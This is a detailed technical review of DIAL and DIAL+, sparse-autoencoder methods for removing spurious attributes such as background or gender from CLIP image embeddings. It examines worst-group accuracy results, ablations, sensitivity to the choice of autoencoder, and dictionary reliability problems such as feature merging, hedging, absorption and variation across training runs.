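| | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | FMoW, ViT-L/14 | ISIC, BiomedCLIP | COVID-19, BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total score, $\alpha$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
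| Strength of removal, $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP for medical images. Yalavarthi and colleagues write that the search ranges vary with the dataset and the model but do not list them, so readers cannot tell whether 0.9 was the top of the range for Waterbirds.

### Results on five datasets

In COVID-19, a set of chest X-rays, the class is pneumonia and the spurious attribute is the patient's gender. In ISIC, the class is whether a skin lesion is malignant, and the spurious attribute is a colored patch. FMoW has 62 classes of buildings and land use, and its groups are the five regions.

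The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Three of the baselines are new here. Group prompt includes the background in the class prompts, Ideal Words averages each class's text embedding over all backgrounds, and PerceptionCLIP first predicts the background and then classifies the object with that background in the prompt.

| Method | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | FMoW | ISIC | COVID-19 |
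|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 78.89 | 73.35 | 41.37 | 31.93 | 18.06 | 42.21 | 44.83 |
| Group prompt | 74.90 | 68.94 | 43.46 | 10.44 | 8.75 | 12.13 | 27.58 |
| Ideal Words | 78.12 | 76.67 | 60.28 | 64.17 | 11.14 | 41.42 | 23.53 |
| Orth-Cali | 77.92 | 77.69 | 54.99 | 58.56 | 19.45 | 21.43 | 44.83 |
| PerceptionCLIP | 76.46 | 78.70 | 59.78 | 54.12 | 12.61 | 41.55 | 48.84 |
| RoboShot | 80.52 | 82.61 | 54.41 | 45.17 | 10.88 | 53.30 | 32.75 |
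| TIE* (guessed attribute labels) | 82.61 | 81.98 | 61.24 | 61.60 | 19.84 | 61.11 | 50.22 |
| TIE (true attribute labels) | 82.63 | 84.60 | 71.35 | 78.82 | 20.19 | 65.87 | 52.17 |
| DIAL | 83.47 | 85.24 | 52.82 | 68.69 | 19.90 | 68.42 | 48.28 |

The TIE* figures for CelebA are from Lu and colleagues, who developed TIE and TIE*. The DIAL paper repeats TIE's figures in the TIE* row, so DIAL's lead over TIE* with ViT-L/14 appears to be 0.6 points instead of 3.3.

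DIAL's largest gain is on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, where worst-group accuracy more than doubles and average accuracy falls by only about a point. With ViT-B/32, it gains 11 points but still does worse than Ideal Words, which only averages text embeddings. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds vary too much for a short description to capture. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the same descriptions work much better with the larger model.

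On CelebA, DIAL has the highest worst-group accuracy with both models, and with ViT-L/14 it also raises average accuracy by more than five points. On FMoW, its gain is under two points, and Orth-Cali, which edits only the text, comes within half a point of DIAL.

The most surprising result is on ISIC, where worst-group accuracy rises by 26 points although DIAL removes only 20% of a subspace chosen with $\alpha = 0.1$. Many lesions in the worst group were probably close to the decision boundary, so a small change to their embeddings was enough to reclassify them. If so, moving the decision threshold slightly might have worked as well, without an SAE. The paper doesn't include this control, though it would be easy to run.

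DIAL had almost no effect on the COVID-19 dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.83% to 48.28%, which fits 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29. Average accuracy fell from 61.81% to 61.11%, which fits 89 and 88 out of 144. If those are the group and dataset sizes, DIAL got one more image right in the worst group and one fewer overall.

Yalavarthi and colleagues also ran DIAL on three larger models. Worst-group accuracy before and after was:

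| Model | CelebA | Waterbirds | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-SO400M) | 79.11 → 82.02 | 61.37 → 66.16 | 25.18 → 25.60 |
| EVA02-E | 80.54 → 86.52 | 37.85 → 56.65 | 15.97 → 16.70 |
| ViT-H | 80.00 → 81.59 | 51.09 → 63.86 | 19.44 → 19.90 |

All nine values go up, which is better evidence for the method than any single score. The gains on FMoW are again too small to mean much.

For retrieval, they searched FairFace with ViT-L/14 and measured MaxSkew in the top 1,000 images against an even split. It fell from 0.30 to 0.11 for gender, from 0.61 to 0.32 for ethnicity and from 1.32 to 0.95 for age. For a single query, the gender change would mean the more common gender's share dropped from about 67% to 56%. The paper doesn't report whether the search still found the right images.

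### What TIE gets and DIAL doesn't

TIE moves image embeddings by a fixed amount. Let $v_a$ be the text embedding of attribute value $a$, scaled to length one. Each image with that value becomes

$$e' = e - \lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \operatorname{avg}\left(e^\top v_a\right)$$

where the average is over images with the value $a$. All images with a water background therefore move the same distance, while a projection removes more from an image with more water. Suppose the average is 0.9. TIE moves the landbird at $(0.4,\ 0.9)$ to $(0.4,\ 0)$, but it moves one with less water, $(0.4,\ 0.5)$, past zero to $(0.4,\ -0.4)$.

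Lu and colleagues nevertheless argue for a fixed shift because it preserves the distribution of the embeddings. In a simplified model with normally distributed features, they found that projection gives higher worst-group accuracy than a shift only when the spurious direction is almost exactly right. They compared their method with RoboShot, which projects every image. DIAL projects only selected images, and only partially, so an inaccurate direction should hurt it less.

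TIE's results in the table use the true background of each test image. TIE* has CLIP guess the background instead, and scores 17 points lower on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. With ViT-B/32, Lu and colleagues nearly closed the gap by training a small network on 1,000 images with labelled backgrounds. A wrong guess in TIE* moves that image's embedding in the wrong direction, while in DIAL it only slightly changes an average. This may be why DIAL does better than TIE* with ViT-L/14, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DIAL does worse by more than eight points with ViT-B/32.

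Some of these differences are no larger than the effect of rewording a prompt. Lu and colleagues tried two other templates for the attribute prompts on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32. Orth-Cali rose from 54.99% to 64.08% with one and 67.14% with the other. PerceptionCLIP fell from 59.78% to 23.37% and 46.20%, and TIE* went to 56.14% and 67.60%. The wording affects DIAL both when it sorts the images and when it computes the cosine in the score, and Yalavarthi and colleagues tested only one wording.

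### Which parts of DIAL matter

Yalavarthi and colleagues tested each factor of the score separately. Worst-group accuracy was:

| | Activation difference only | Cosine only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 83.33 | 82.78 | 83.47 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 85.39 | 85.35 | 85.24 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 52.68 | 48.12 | 52.82 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 68.85 | 50.29 | 68.69 |
| ISIC | 68.42 | 55.84 | 68.42 |
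| COVID-19 | 48.28 | 34.48 | 48.28 |

The activation difference, which Joseph and colleagues computed from true labels, does as well alone as the full score. DIAL still needs the attribute's name to sort the images, but it doesn't need to compare the name with any decoder direction. That comparison works poorly by itself on every dataset except CelebA, probably because word embeddings match decoder directions only loosely.

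It is less clear why the guessed labels work. The CLIP-score rule of Bărbălau and colleagues also relies on CLIP's scores for the attribute, and it mostly failed. Their method differs from DIAL in several other ways, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that guessed labels may not work as well in other settings.

Editing only selected images matters most on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. When DIAL edited every image, worst-group accuracy was 51.56%, 17 points lower than in the main results. In the other four cases, selecting images raised worst-group accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 points. These differences use the main results for DIAL because, in three of the five cases, the paper's own comparison lists DIAL+ figures as the results with selection.

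Projection did much better than ablation in the paper's charts. Yalavarthi and colleagues think this is because ablation leaves in place latents that hold part of the attribute but were not identified by the score, while projection also removes whatever those latents contribute along the chosen directions. This is likely because the SAE, the sparser Matryoshka version from Zaigrajew and colleagues, keeps many weak latents active, so traces of water could be spread across many of them.

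### How much depends on the SAE

DIAL works with any SAE, but not equally well. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset | No editing | BatchTopK SAE | JumpReLU SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.20 / 73.35 | 87.35 / 84.44 | 87.74 / 84.44 | 86.87 / 85.24 |
| Waterbirds | 83.72 / 31.93 | 71.98 / 41.51 | 77.80 / 56.01 | 82.6 / 68.69 |
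| ISIC | 70.21 / 42.21 | 69.57 / 58.73 | 72.16 / 66.67 | 70.71 / 68.42 |
| COVID-19 | 61.81 / 44.83 | 46.52 / 20.69 | 58.33 / 34.48 | 61.11 / 48.28 |

The choice of SAE hardly matters on CelebA but makes a difference of 27 points on Waterbirds. On COVID-19, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs do worse than plain CLIP on the worst group.

Reconstruction quality is a likely reason. On Waterbirds, three SAEs with reconstruction losses of 0.44, 0.075 and 0.019 gave worst-group accuracies of 41.51%, 49.31% and 68.51%, and average accuracy rose in the same order. If the reconstruction loses information about the bird, removing information about the water can't restore it. However, this comparison covers only three SAEs, which differ in more than their loss. The paper doesn't report accuracy on reconstructions with nothing removed, which would show how much the SAE alone affects performance. It is also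 inconsistent about which embedding DIAL edits. The main text applies the projection to the reconstruction $\hat e$, while the printed search algorithm applies it to the original embedding $e$.

Someone without a suitable SAE could train one on the images in question. Yalavarthi and colleagues tried this with three datasets:

| SAE trained on | Worst group, plain CLIP | Worst group, DIAL |
|---|---|---|
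| CelebA (about 140,000 images) | 73.35 | 84.71 |
| Waterbirds (about 4,600 images) | 31.93 | 49.31 |
| FMoW | 18.16 | 18.16 |

The paper's conclusion that these SAEs improve worst-group accuracy holds for CelebA, but FMoW shows no gain. The Waterbirds result, which the paper calls slightly worse, is 19 points below the result with the pretrained SAE. One possible cause is the small number of Waterbirds images. Another is that nearly all waterbirds in the training set are on water, so the SAE can reconstruct most of those images using a single latent for both the bird and the water. Removing that latent would also remove the bird.

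The paper also gives average monosemanticity scores of 0.42 to 0.56 for its SAEs. It says that a score between 0.4 and 0.5 corresponds to 65–70% agreement with human judgement, citing the user study by Pach and colleagues. But the agreement rates in that study depend on the difference between two latents' scores, so they don't measure how often people find a latent with a score of 0.45 coherent.

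### What "no additional data" leaves out

DIAL runs without class or attribute labels. It also has a way to choose its settings without labels, which is rare among these methods. Yalavarthi and colleagues describe it as needing no training and no additional data, but its SAE still needs training images, which for the general models came from CC3M. No suitable SAE existed for BiomedCLIP, so they trained one on embeddings from PMC-15M, a collection of 15 million biomedical image–text pairs.

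DIAL also needs a whole collection of images, because it computes its averages, centroids and neighbours from that collection. It can't classify a single new photograph without keeping statistics from earlier ones. This makes its data needs more similar to those of TIE* than the paper suggests when it lists TIE* as needing additional data. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, also note that methods like TIE* use training data to set the size of the shift. But that size is only an average over images with guessed labels, so TIE* could compute it on the test images, as DIAL seems to do with its activation averages.

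Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use "zero-shot" even more broadly. Their method, DAT, lowers an image's similarity to a group's prompt if the image lies in a region where reference images from that group are sparse. The reference images come from the training or validation set, in equal numbers per group. A variant, DAT*, uses CLIP to predict the attribute of each reference image, but its formula still appears to use the class label. They call both versions zero-shot because neither updates the model.

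The search ranges are harder to assess than the data because the paper doesn't say how Yalavarthi and colleagues chose them. They set the ranges separately for each dataset and acknowledge that the search relies on the ranges it is given. If they chose them after seeing how different values affected accuracy, the method used labels indirectly. Running all five datasets with the same ranges would show how much of the gain depends on setting them separately.

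## DIAL+: finding the spurious attribute without its name

DIAL works only if someone already knows the spurious attribute, such as background or gender. Parent and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call it an ongoing challenge to determine which spurious correlations a vision-language model encodes, because nobody knows all of its biases in advance. In the same paper as DIAL, Yalavarthi and colleagues propose DIAL+, a variant that doesn't need the attribute's name. It switches off one latent at a time and looks for those whose removal often changes CLIP's answer on suspicious images.

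DIAL+ needs the class names as well as the image embeddings, although according to the paper it needs only the embeddings. It needs the names because it tracks changes in the zero-shot prediction, which CLIP makes by comparing images with class prompts.

### From changed predictions to a list of latents

DIAL+ selects latents in four steps:

1. For each image $i$, set each latent to zero in turn and decode again. The latents that change the zero-shot prediction form the set $I_i$.
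2. Pool these sets over all images.
3. Flag the images that a spurious attribute may have affected, using DIAL's centroid and neighbour tests.
4. For each latent $j$ in the pool, count the flagged images whose prediction it changes, and keep the $k$ latents with the highest counts:

$$\nu_j = \sum_{i \in \text{flagged}} \mathbf{1}\left[j \in I_i\right]$$

DIAL+ then prunes these latents and projects their decoder directions out of the flagged images, as DIAL does.

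The paper calls $\nu_j$ an activation frequency, but the formula counts changed predictions, so a latent that is active on every flagged image but never changes a prediction scores zero. The pooling step doesn't affect the ranking, since a latent outside the pool would have a count of zero.

With two classes, there is a simple condition for a latent to change the prediction. Let $p_1$ be the text embedding of the predicted class and $p_2$ that of the other class, both of length one. The margin $m$ and the contribution $r_j$ of latent $j$ are

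$$m = \hat e^\top (p_1 - p_2), \qquad r_j = z_j\, d_j^\top (p_1 - p_2)$$

Ablating the latent leaves a margin of $m - r_j$, so the prediction changes when $r_j > m$. (Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image embedding, but this is the same for both classes and can't change which one wins.)

Take a made-up landbird over water that CLIP calls a waterbird with a margin of 0.20:

| Latent | Contribution to the margin | Margin without it | Prediction without it |
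|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.50 | −0.30 | Landbird |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.15 | Waterbird |
| Landbird shape | −0.35 | 0.55 | Waterbird |

Only the water latent changes the answer. If six of the image's ten nearest neighbours have the pseudo-label "landbird", DIAL+ flags the image and adds one to the water latent's count. Over 200 flagged images, the counts might be 80 for water, 50 for forest and 15 for waterbird shape. With $k = 2$, DIAL+ removes water and forest. If the decoder directions are at right angles and the removal strength is 0.9, water's contribution to this image falls from 0.50 to 0.05. The margin becomes −0.25, and CLIP correctly predicts "landbird".

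The count is a sensible measure because, when CLIP is wrong, ablating a latent can correct the answer only if the latent supported the error. A property that misleads CLIP on many images can therefore produce a high count, while an oddity of one photograph adds only one.

### Latents that hide each other

Suppose a lake activates two latents, one for open water and one for waves. Each contributes 0.2 to the wrong answer, and everything else in the image contributes −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. Removing either latent alone leaves a margin of 0.1, so CLIP still predicts "waterbird". Removing both would lower the margin to −0.1 and correct the error, but DIAL+ never does this, so neither latent gets a count for the image.

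More generally, if an attribute contributes $R$ in total and the SAE spreads it evenly over $n$ latents, the test detects it only in images where the margin is below $R/n$. For example, an attribute that contributes 0.4 through a single latent is detectable when the margin is below 0.4, but if the SAE spreads that contribution evenly over four latents, the margin must be below 0.1. Whether DIAL+ detects a background therefore depends on how many latents the SAE happens to spread it over. This is a realistic concern because the kind of SAE that Yalavarthi and colleagues use has roughly a thousand active latents per image.

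They prefer projection for removing an attribute, because ablation can leave other spurious latents in place. But DIAL+ uses ablation to find the spurious latents, ablating only one latent at a time.

Testing pairs would solve the problem in the lake example, but 1,050 active latents make about 550,000 pairs per image. Dropping the yes-or-no test and averaging the contributions $r_j$ over the flagged images would take much less computation. This is close to the gradient attribution of Dreyer and colleagues. Both lake latents would then get 0.2 for this image. The paper doesn't compare its test with this alternative.

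### When the bird changes the answer

The test can also count core attributes. In an image of a waterbird in a forest, the bird's shape might contribute 0.45 to "waterbird" and the forest −0.40, so CLIP gets it right with a margin of 0.05. Ablating the forest latent only makes CLIP more confident, but ablating the shape latent changes the answer to "landbird". DIAL+ may well flag this image, because CLIP probably calls most of the neighbouring forest images landbirds. If DIAL+ does flag it, it adds one to the shape latent's count.

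If bird and background were the only evidence in an image, and each had one latent, there would be three cases:

| Bird and background | CLIP's answer | Latent that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Support the same class | Right | Neither |
| Disagree, background stronger | Wrong | Background |
| Disagree, bird stronger | Right | Bird |

The background then gets a higher total count than the bird only if CLIP is wrong on most of the flagged images where the two disagree, and checking that requires class labels.

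This problem may be less severe with real dictionaries. An SAE could easily have separate latents for gulls, ducks and pelicans, each with a few counts, and a single water latent with counts from images of every species. The splitting that can hide a background would then keep core attributes out of the top $k$ instead.

### Relying on wrong pseudo-labels

DIAL+ relies on the flagged images both to find the latents and to decide which images to edit. The flags come from pseudo-labels, which are least reliable where the bias is strong.

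Suppose 100 images of landbirds over water have embeddings that lie close together, and CLIP classifies 90 of them as waterbirds. About nine of each image's ten nearest neighbours then have the pseudo-label "waterbird". The neighbour test doesn't flag the 90 misclassified images, because their pseudo-labels match those of most of their neighbours. It flags the ten that CLIP classified correctly, and in those the latent that changes the prediction represents the landbird's shape. The centroid test can also miss the 90 errors, as it can in DIAL. DIAL+ would then remove the bird's shape from the only ten images with correct predictions.

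The flags must have worked better than this on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, where DIAL+ raised worst-group accuracy from 31.93% to 69.18%. Since DIAL+ edits only flagged images, it must have flagged and corrected at least 37% of the images in the original worst group, which is more than half of that group's errors. This may be because an image's nearest neighbours often show the same species on another background, so many of these neighbours have the right pseudo-label.

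### Results beside DIAL and plain zero-shot

Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. RoboShot is a useful comparison because its user doesn't have to name the spurious attribute either, although the method still gets the name from a language model.

| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | RoboShot | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 84.27 / 78.89 | 84.77 / 80.52 | 85.54 / 83.47 | 85.28 / 83.42 |
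| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 81.20 / 73.35 | 85.54 / 82.61 | 86.87 / 85.24 | 86.54 / 85.15 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 68.48 / 41.37 | 71.92 / 54.41 | 71.88 / 52.82 | 68.48 / 42.26 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 83.72 / 31.93 | 64.43 / 45.17 | 82.60 / 68.69 | 82.25 / 69.18 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 26.02 / 18.06 | 19.79 / 10.88 | 26.09 / 19.90 | 26.23 / 19.24 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 70.21 / 42.21 | 59.84 / 53.30 | 70.71 / 68.42 | 68.93 / 65.45 |
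| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 61.81 / 44.83 | 53.10 / 32.75 | 61.11 / 48.28 | 61.11 / 48.28 |

On CelebA, leaving out the words "male" and "female" lowers DIAL+'s worst-group accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, DIAL+ does half a point better than DIAL. On the skin lesions in ISIC, it gains 23 points, though average accuracy falls by 1.3 points.

On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, by contrast, DIAL+ raises worst-group accuracy by less than a point and leaves average accuracy unchanged from no intervention. DIAL gained more than 11 points with the same model, the same flagging tests and the same kind of projection, so the problem is probably the latents DIAL+ selected or its settings.

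Yalavarthi and colleagues describe the two variants as comparable and don't discuss this exception. They attribute weak results on Waterbirds to backgrounds too varied for a short description to capture. That can't be the reason here, because DIAL+ uses no description and still does worse than DIAL. If several latents share the background in the smaller model, they could be masking each other, but this is only a guess.

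The other two gains are small. On FMoW, worst-group accuracy rises by 1.2 points, which leaves it slightly below Orth-Cali's 19.45%. The test may also be less informative on FMoW because the dataset has 62 classes. CLIP is right on only about a quarter of the images, and its top classes may often be nearly tied, so a latent unrelated to the world region could change its prediction. On COVID-19, the figures are identical to DIAL's, so the gain is probably a single image.

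DIAL+ still has higher worst-group accuracy than RoboShot in six of the seven rows. But the paper gives no error ranges, and it reports results only for DIAL in the tests on three larger models, other SAEs and image retrieval.

### Choosing the settings

The paper lists its settings for DIAL but not for DIAL+, and it never gives $k$. The choice of $k$ could matter a lot, since using a fixed number of latents worked less well in DIAL than using a share of the total score.

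DIAL+ searches for the settings that minimise the number of images its tests flag as affected. It can't choose the settings by DIAL's neutrality score because it has no texts for the attribute.

This count can fall even if DIAL+ removes the bird instead of the background. CLIP then has to classify images by background, so images with similar backgrounds get the same pseudo-label. Pseudo-labels agree with those of their neighbours, and few images stay flagged, just as when DIAL+ removes the background and CLIP classifies by the bird. The search could also lower the count by choosing a number of neighbours and a text weight that flag few images. The paper mentions this criterion in one sentence and gives the full search algorithm only for the version that uses attribute texts, so it isn't clear whether anything prevents this.

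### Whether DIAL+ found the attribute

Yalavarthi and colleagues say that DIAL+ detects spurious features and that experts can inspect the directions it finds. But they don't list the latents it selected on any dataset, show the images that activate them, or test whether these latents respond to the known attribute. Others might have been able to check this with the code, but the *DIAL* repository still had none in August 2026.

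The paper's interpretability score averages over all latents in each SAE, so it doesn't show what the few removed latents represent. Heatmaps of the image regions that influence CLIP are more relevant. In these, CLIP's focus moves from the background to the bird on Waterbirds, and towards hair, eyebrows and facial hair on CelebA. However, the paper presents the heatmaps as results of DIAL, which is given the attribute's name. Facial hair is also a strong sign of gender, so the CelebA example doesn't clearly show that gender was removed.

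Higher worst-group accuracy isn't enough to identify the attribute. Suppose DIAL+ removes a latent that is equally active on every image and always favors "landbird". This latent carries no information about the background, but removing it makes "waterbird" more likely everywhere. With made-up numbers and groups of equal size, the effect could be:

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
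| Landbird on land | 95% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 80% | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 40% | 62% |
| Waterbird on water | 90% | 95% |
| Average | 76% | 79% |

Removing the latent raises worst-group accuracy by 22 points and also raises average accuracy, but CLIP relies on the background as much as before. The removed latent does not represent the spurious attribute.

A direct check would compare the selected latents with attribute labels that DIAL+ never used. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) does this for another detection method, which nudges a classifier's representation of an image along a gradient and records how each concept's activation changes. On Waterbirds, the nudge strengthened a sea concept in images that the classifier had wrongly left out of a class and weakened it in images wrongly included. The paper converts these changes into bias scores and compares them with the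 true backgrounds. Concepts scoring above 0.55 mostly responded to the background.

It also tested models trained without a bias, on colored images of handwritten digits. None of their concepts scored above 0.7. This is a useful control, but some concepts may have scored between 0.55 and 0.7, which would have counted as biased.

Among other measures, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which would be easy to apply to DIAL+. For a latent and a label, it is

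$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{n_{11} n_{00} - n_{10} n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{00}+n_{10})(n_{00}+n_{01})}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of images where the latent is active and the attribute is present, $n_{10}$ the number where only the latent is active, $n_{01}$ the number where only the attribute is present, and $n_{00}$ the number with neither. A latent active on 90 of 100 water images and 20 of 100 land images has a coefficient of 0.70. A latent active equally often on both backgrounds has a coefficient of zero. The images should have balanced groups, because otherwise a latent for waterbird shape would also score high.

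The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, but its peer review is less reassuring than usual. According to ICLR (2026), reports of collusion attempts and threats that year led the organisers to freeze the discussion and reset all review scores to what they were before authors replied. New area chairs then had to infer how each discussion would have ended.

Not knowing which latents DIAL+ removed also makes side effects harder to find. *WRING Out The Bias* (2026) warns that projecting out one concept can strengthen biases in concepts nobody considered, and that an evaluation can miss this. The accuracies for DIAL+ cover only one known attribute per dataset, so they could miss this too. If a list of the removed latents showed that DIAL+ had removed background latents from Waterbirds, for example, someone could test other attributes that overlap with background.

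## How reliable the learned dictionary is

DIAL, DIAL+ and S&P TopK all work best if the spurious attribute has latents of its own. SAE training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstructions, whether or not each latent stands for one attribute.

### When two attributes share a latent

Suppose waterbird shape and water background have orthogonal unit directions $b$ and $w$. If every image has both attributes at strength 1, the SAE has to reconstruct $b + w$. With separate latents, both activations are 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A merged latent with direction $(b + w)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Merging has a similar advantage in a TopK SAE, because it uses one of the $k$ active latents instead of two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features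 always occur together, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Now suppose that 95 of 100 images have both attributes and the other five have only one. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, the averages per image are:

| Latents in the dictionary | L1 penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and water | 1.95 | 0 |
| Merged only | 1.38 | 0.025 |
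| Merged, bird and water | 1.39 | 0 |

The merged latent alone does better than the two separate ones when the penalty weight, $\lambda$, is above about 0.04. With only the merged latent, the best reconstruction of a waterbird on land is $(b + w)/2$, which keeps half of the bird and adds water that isn't in the picture.

If the dictionary has room for all three latents, keeping the merged one lowers the loss at any $\lambda$, even if the attributes rarely occur together, because it saves 0.59 each time they do. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a similar case, where an SAE that already has latents for red and for triangles may also learn one for "red triangle". A real SAE doesn't have enough latents to do this for every pair, so merging common pairs lowers the loss most.

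When the dictionary has all three latents, the water latent is active only when there is no waterbird. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird. On water images, the merged latent would therefore have an average activation of 1.20, and the water latent 0.15. Ranking latents by this average, as Joseph and colleagues do, would put the merged latent first, and ablating it would remove the bird along with the water.

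The risk that an SAE merges two features into one latent depends on the images used to train it. In a general web collection, water appears with boats, swimmers and bridges, so it probably gets its own latent. Merging is more likely when the SAE is trained on the biased dataset itself, as in DIAL's test with an SAE trained on Waterbirds.

Weaker correlations are less of a problem. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data in which one feature appeared in 20% of the examples that contained a second feature and 10% of those that didn't. SAEs with as many latents as features learned the two separately. The arithmetic above predicts this, because at the penalties they used, merging the features would have increased the reconstruction error by more than it reduced the sparsity penalty.

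### Feature hedging

An SAE with fewer latents than there are attributes can mix attributes in a single latent, even without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. A latent that represents only one of two correlated attributes leaves the other unexplained, so adding a little of the second attribute to the latent lowers the squared error on average.

This happened in an SAE that had one latent for two features. The second feature was present in a fifth of the cases with the first and never without it. The latent learned mostly the first feature, but its cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of that with the first. Similarly, if canoes appeared in a fifth of lake images and nowhere else, a latent for lakes could include a small part of the canoe feature. Ablating that latent would then remove some of the canoe feature's direction from the embedding of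 every lake image.

A stronger L1 penalty didn't help in this case, though it did when the second feature could also occur alone and was only weakly correlated with the first. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent learned the first feature minus some of the second, whatever the penalty. Similarly, a latent for landbird shape on Waterbirds could partly encode the absence of water.

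To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement expected from random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but the largest, with 65,536, still showed some. All of these SAEs were trained on language model activations, so the size at which hedging becomes a problem in CLIP is unknown.

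Matryoshka SAEs are more vulnerable to this problem because their inner levels act as small SAEs. This applies to the models of Pach and colleagues, but perhaps not to those of Zaigrajew and colleagues, in which any latent can be among the strongest for an image.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. For example, instead of one latent for water, the SAE has separate latents for oceans, lakes, rivers and swimming pools. Ablating the ocean and lake latents then doesn't change the embedding of a river photograph.

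Projection does somewhat better, because the narrow latents share a water component. Suppose each kind of water has the direction $(w + x_i)/\sqrt{2}$, where $w$ is the shared component, $x_i$ is specific to that kind, and all these vectors are orthogonal. After projecting out the directions for $m$ kinds, an image of another kind keeps $1/(m+1)$ of its component along $w$. Removing oceans and lakes would therefore leave a third of the shared water component in the river photograph, and removing nine kinds would leave a tenth. Projecting out a handful of latents can greatly weaken a split attribute, but removing the attribute completely requires many.

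In feature absorption, the SAE still learns a latent for a broad attribute, but that latent fails to activate on some inputs that have the attribute. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for cities in the USA that isn't active for New York or Detroit, because those cities have latents of their own. Similarly, a harbour always contains water, so a harbour latent can include water in its own direction, and the SAE then uses one fewer active latent by leaving the water latent off. Absorption is a form of merging in which one attribute implies the other.

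The effect on removal depends on the method. Let the first coordinate represent water and the second represent what is specific to harbours. The water latent has the decoder direction $(1, 0)$. Its encoder direction can be $(1, -1)$, which keeps it off for harbours by giving a lake a score of 1 and a harbour a score of 0.

| Method | Lake, originally (1, 0) | Harbour, originally (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
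| Ablate the water latent | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Project out its decoder direction | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Project out its encoder direction | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

Only decoder projection removes the water from both images. This may be another reason projection did better than ablation in DIAL. It also suggests a weakness in S&P TopK's use of encoder directions, although its weighted sum could compensate if it includes the harbour latent.

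According to Chanin and colleagues, absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower, so changing the dictionary's size can't fix both problems.

### Which latents recur in another training run

If an SAE's latents reflect how CLIP represents images, a second SAE trained on the same embeddings should learn them too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of the directions. Standard SAEs have no such guarantee, because each run starts from different random weights and can learn a different dictionary.

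Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP and three similar models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For SigLIP2, they trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents from different random starts. They paired each latent in one dictionary with exactly one latent in the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

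$$\mathrm{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} d_j^\top d'_{\pi(j)}$$

Stability was only 0.16 for the whole dictionary, but 0.92 for the 512 latents with the highest average activation, which account for about 99% of all activation. If those 512 pair up with one another, the other 3,584 latents have an average cosine of about 0.05 with their partners, so they are practically unrelated across runs.

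The recurring latents include ones for "red" and "two women". Many rare latents also made sense, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, but another run might not find them. This suggests that the method is better suited to removing gender or water, which are common in photographs, than something like a calibration patch on skin photographs, unless the SAE was trained on images where such patches are common.

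Papadimitriou and colleagues tested different random starts only on SigLIP2. For CLIP, they varied the mix of images and captions from 5:1 to 1:5 and found that the most active latents stayed in similar places in a two-dimensional plot, which is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement across random starts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on language models. It counts a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same latent in the other SAE, with cosines of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single training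 run misses features that another would find.

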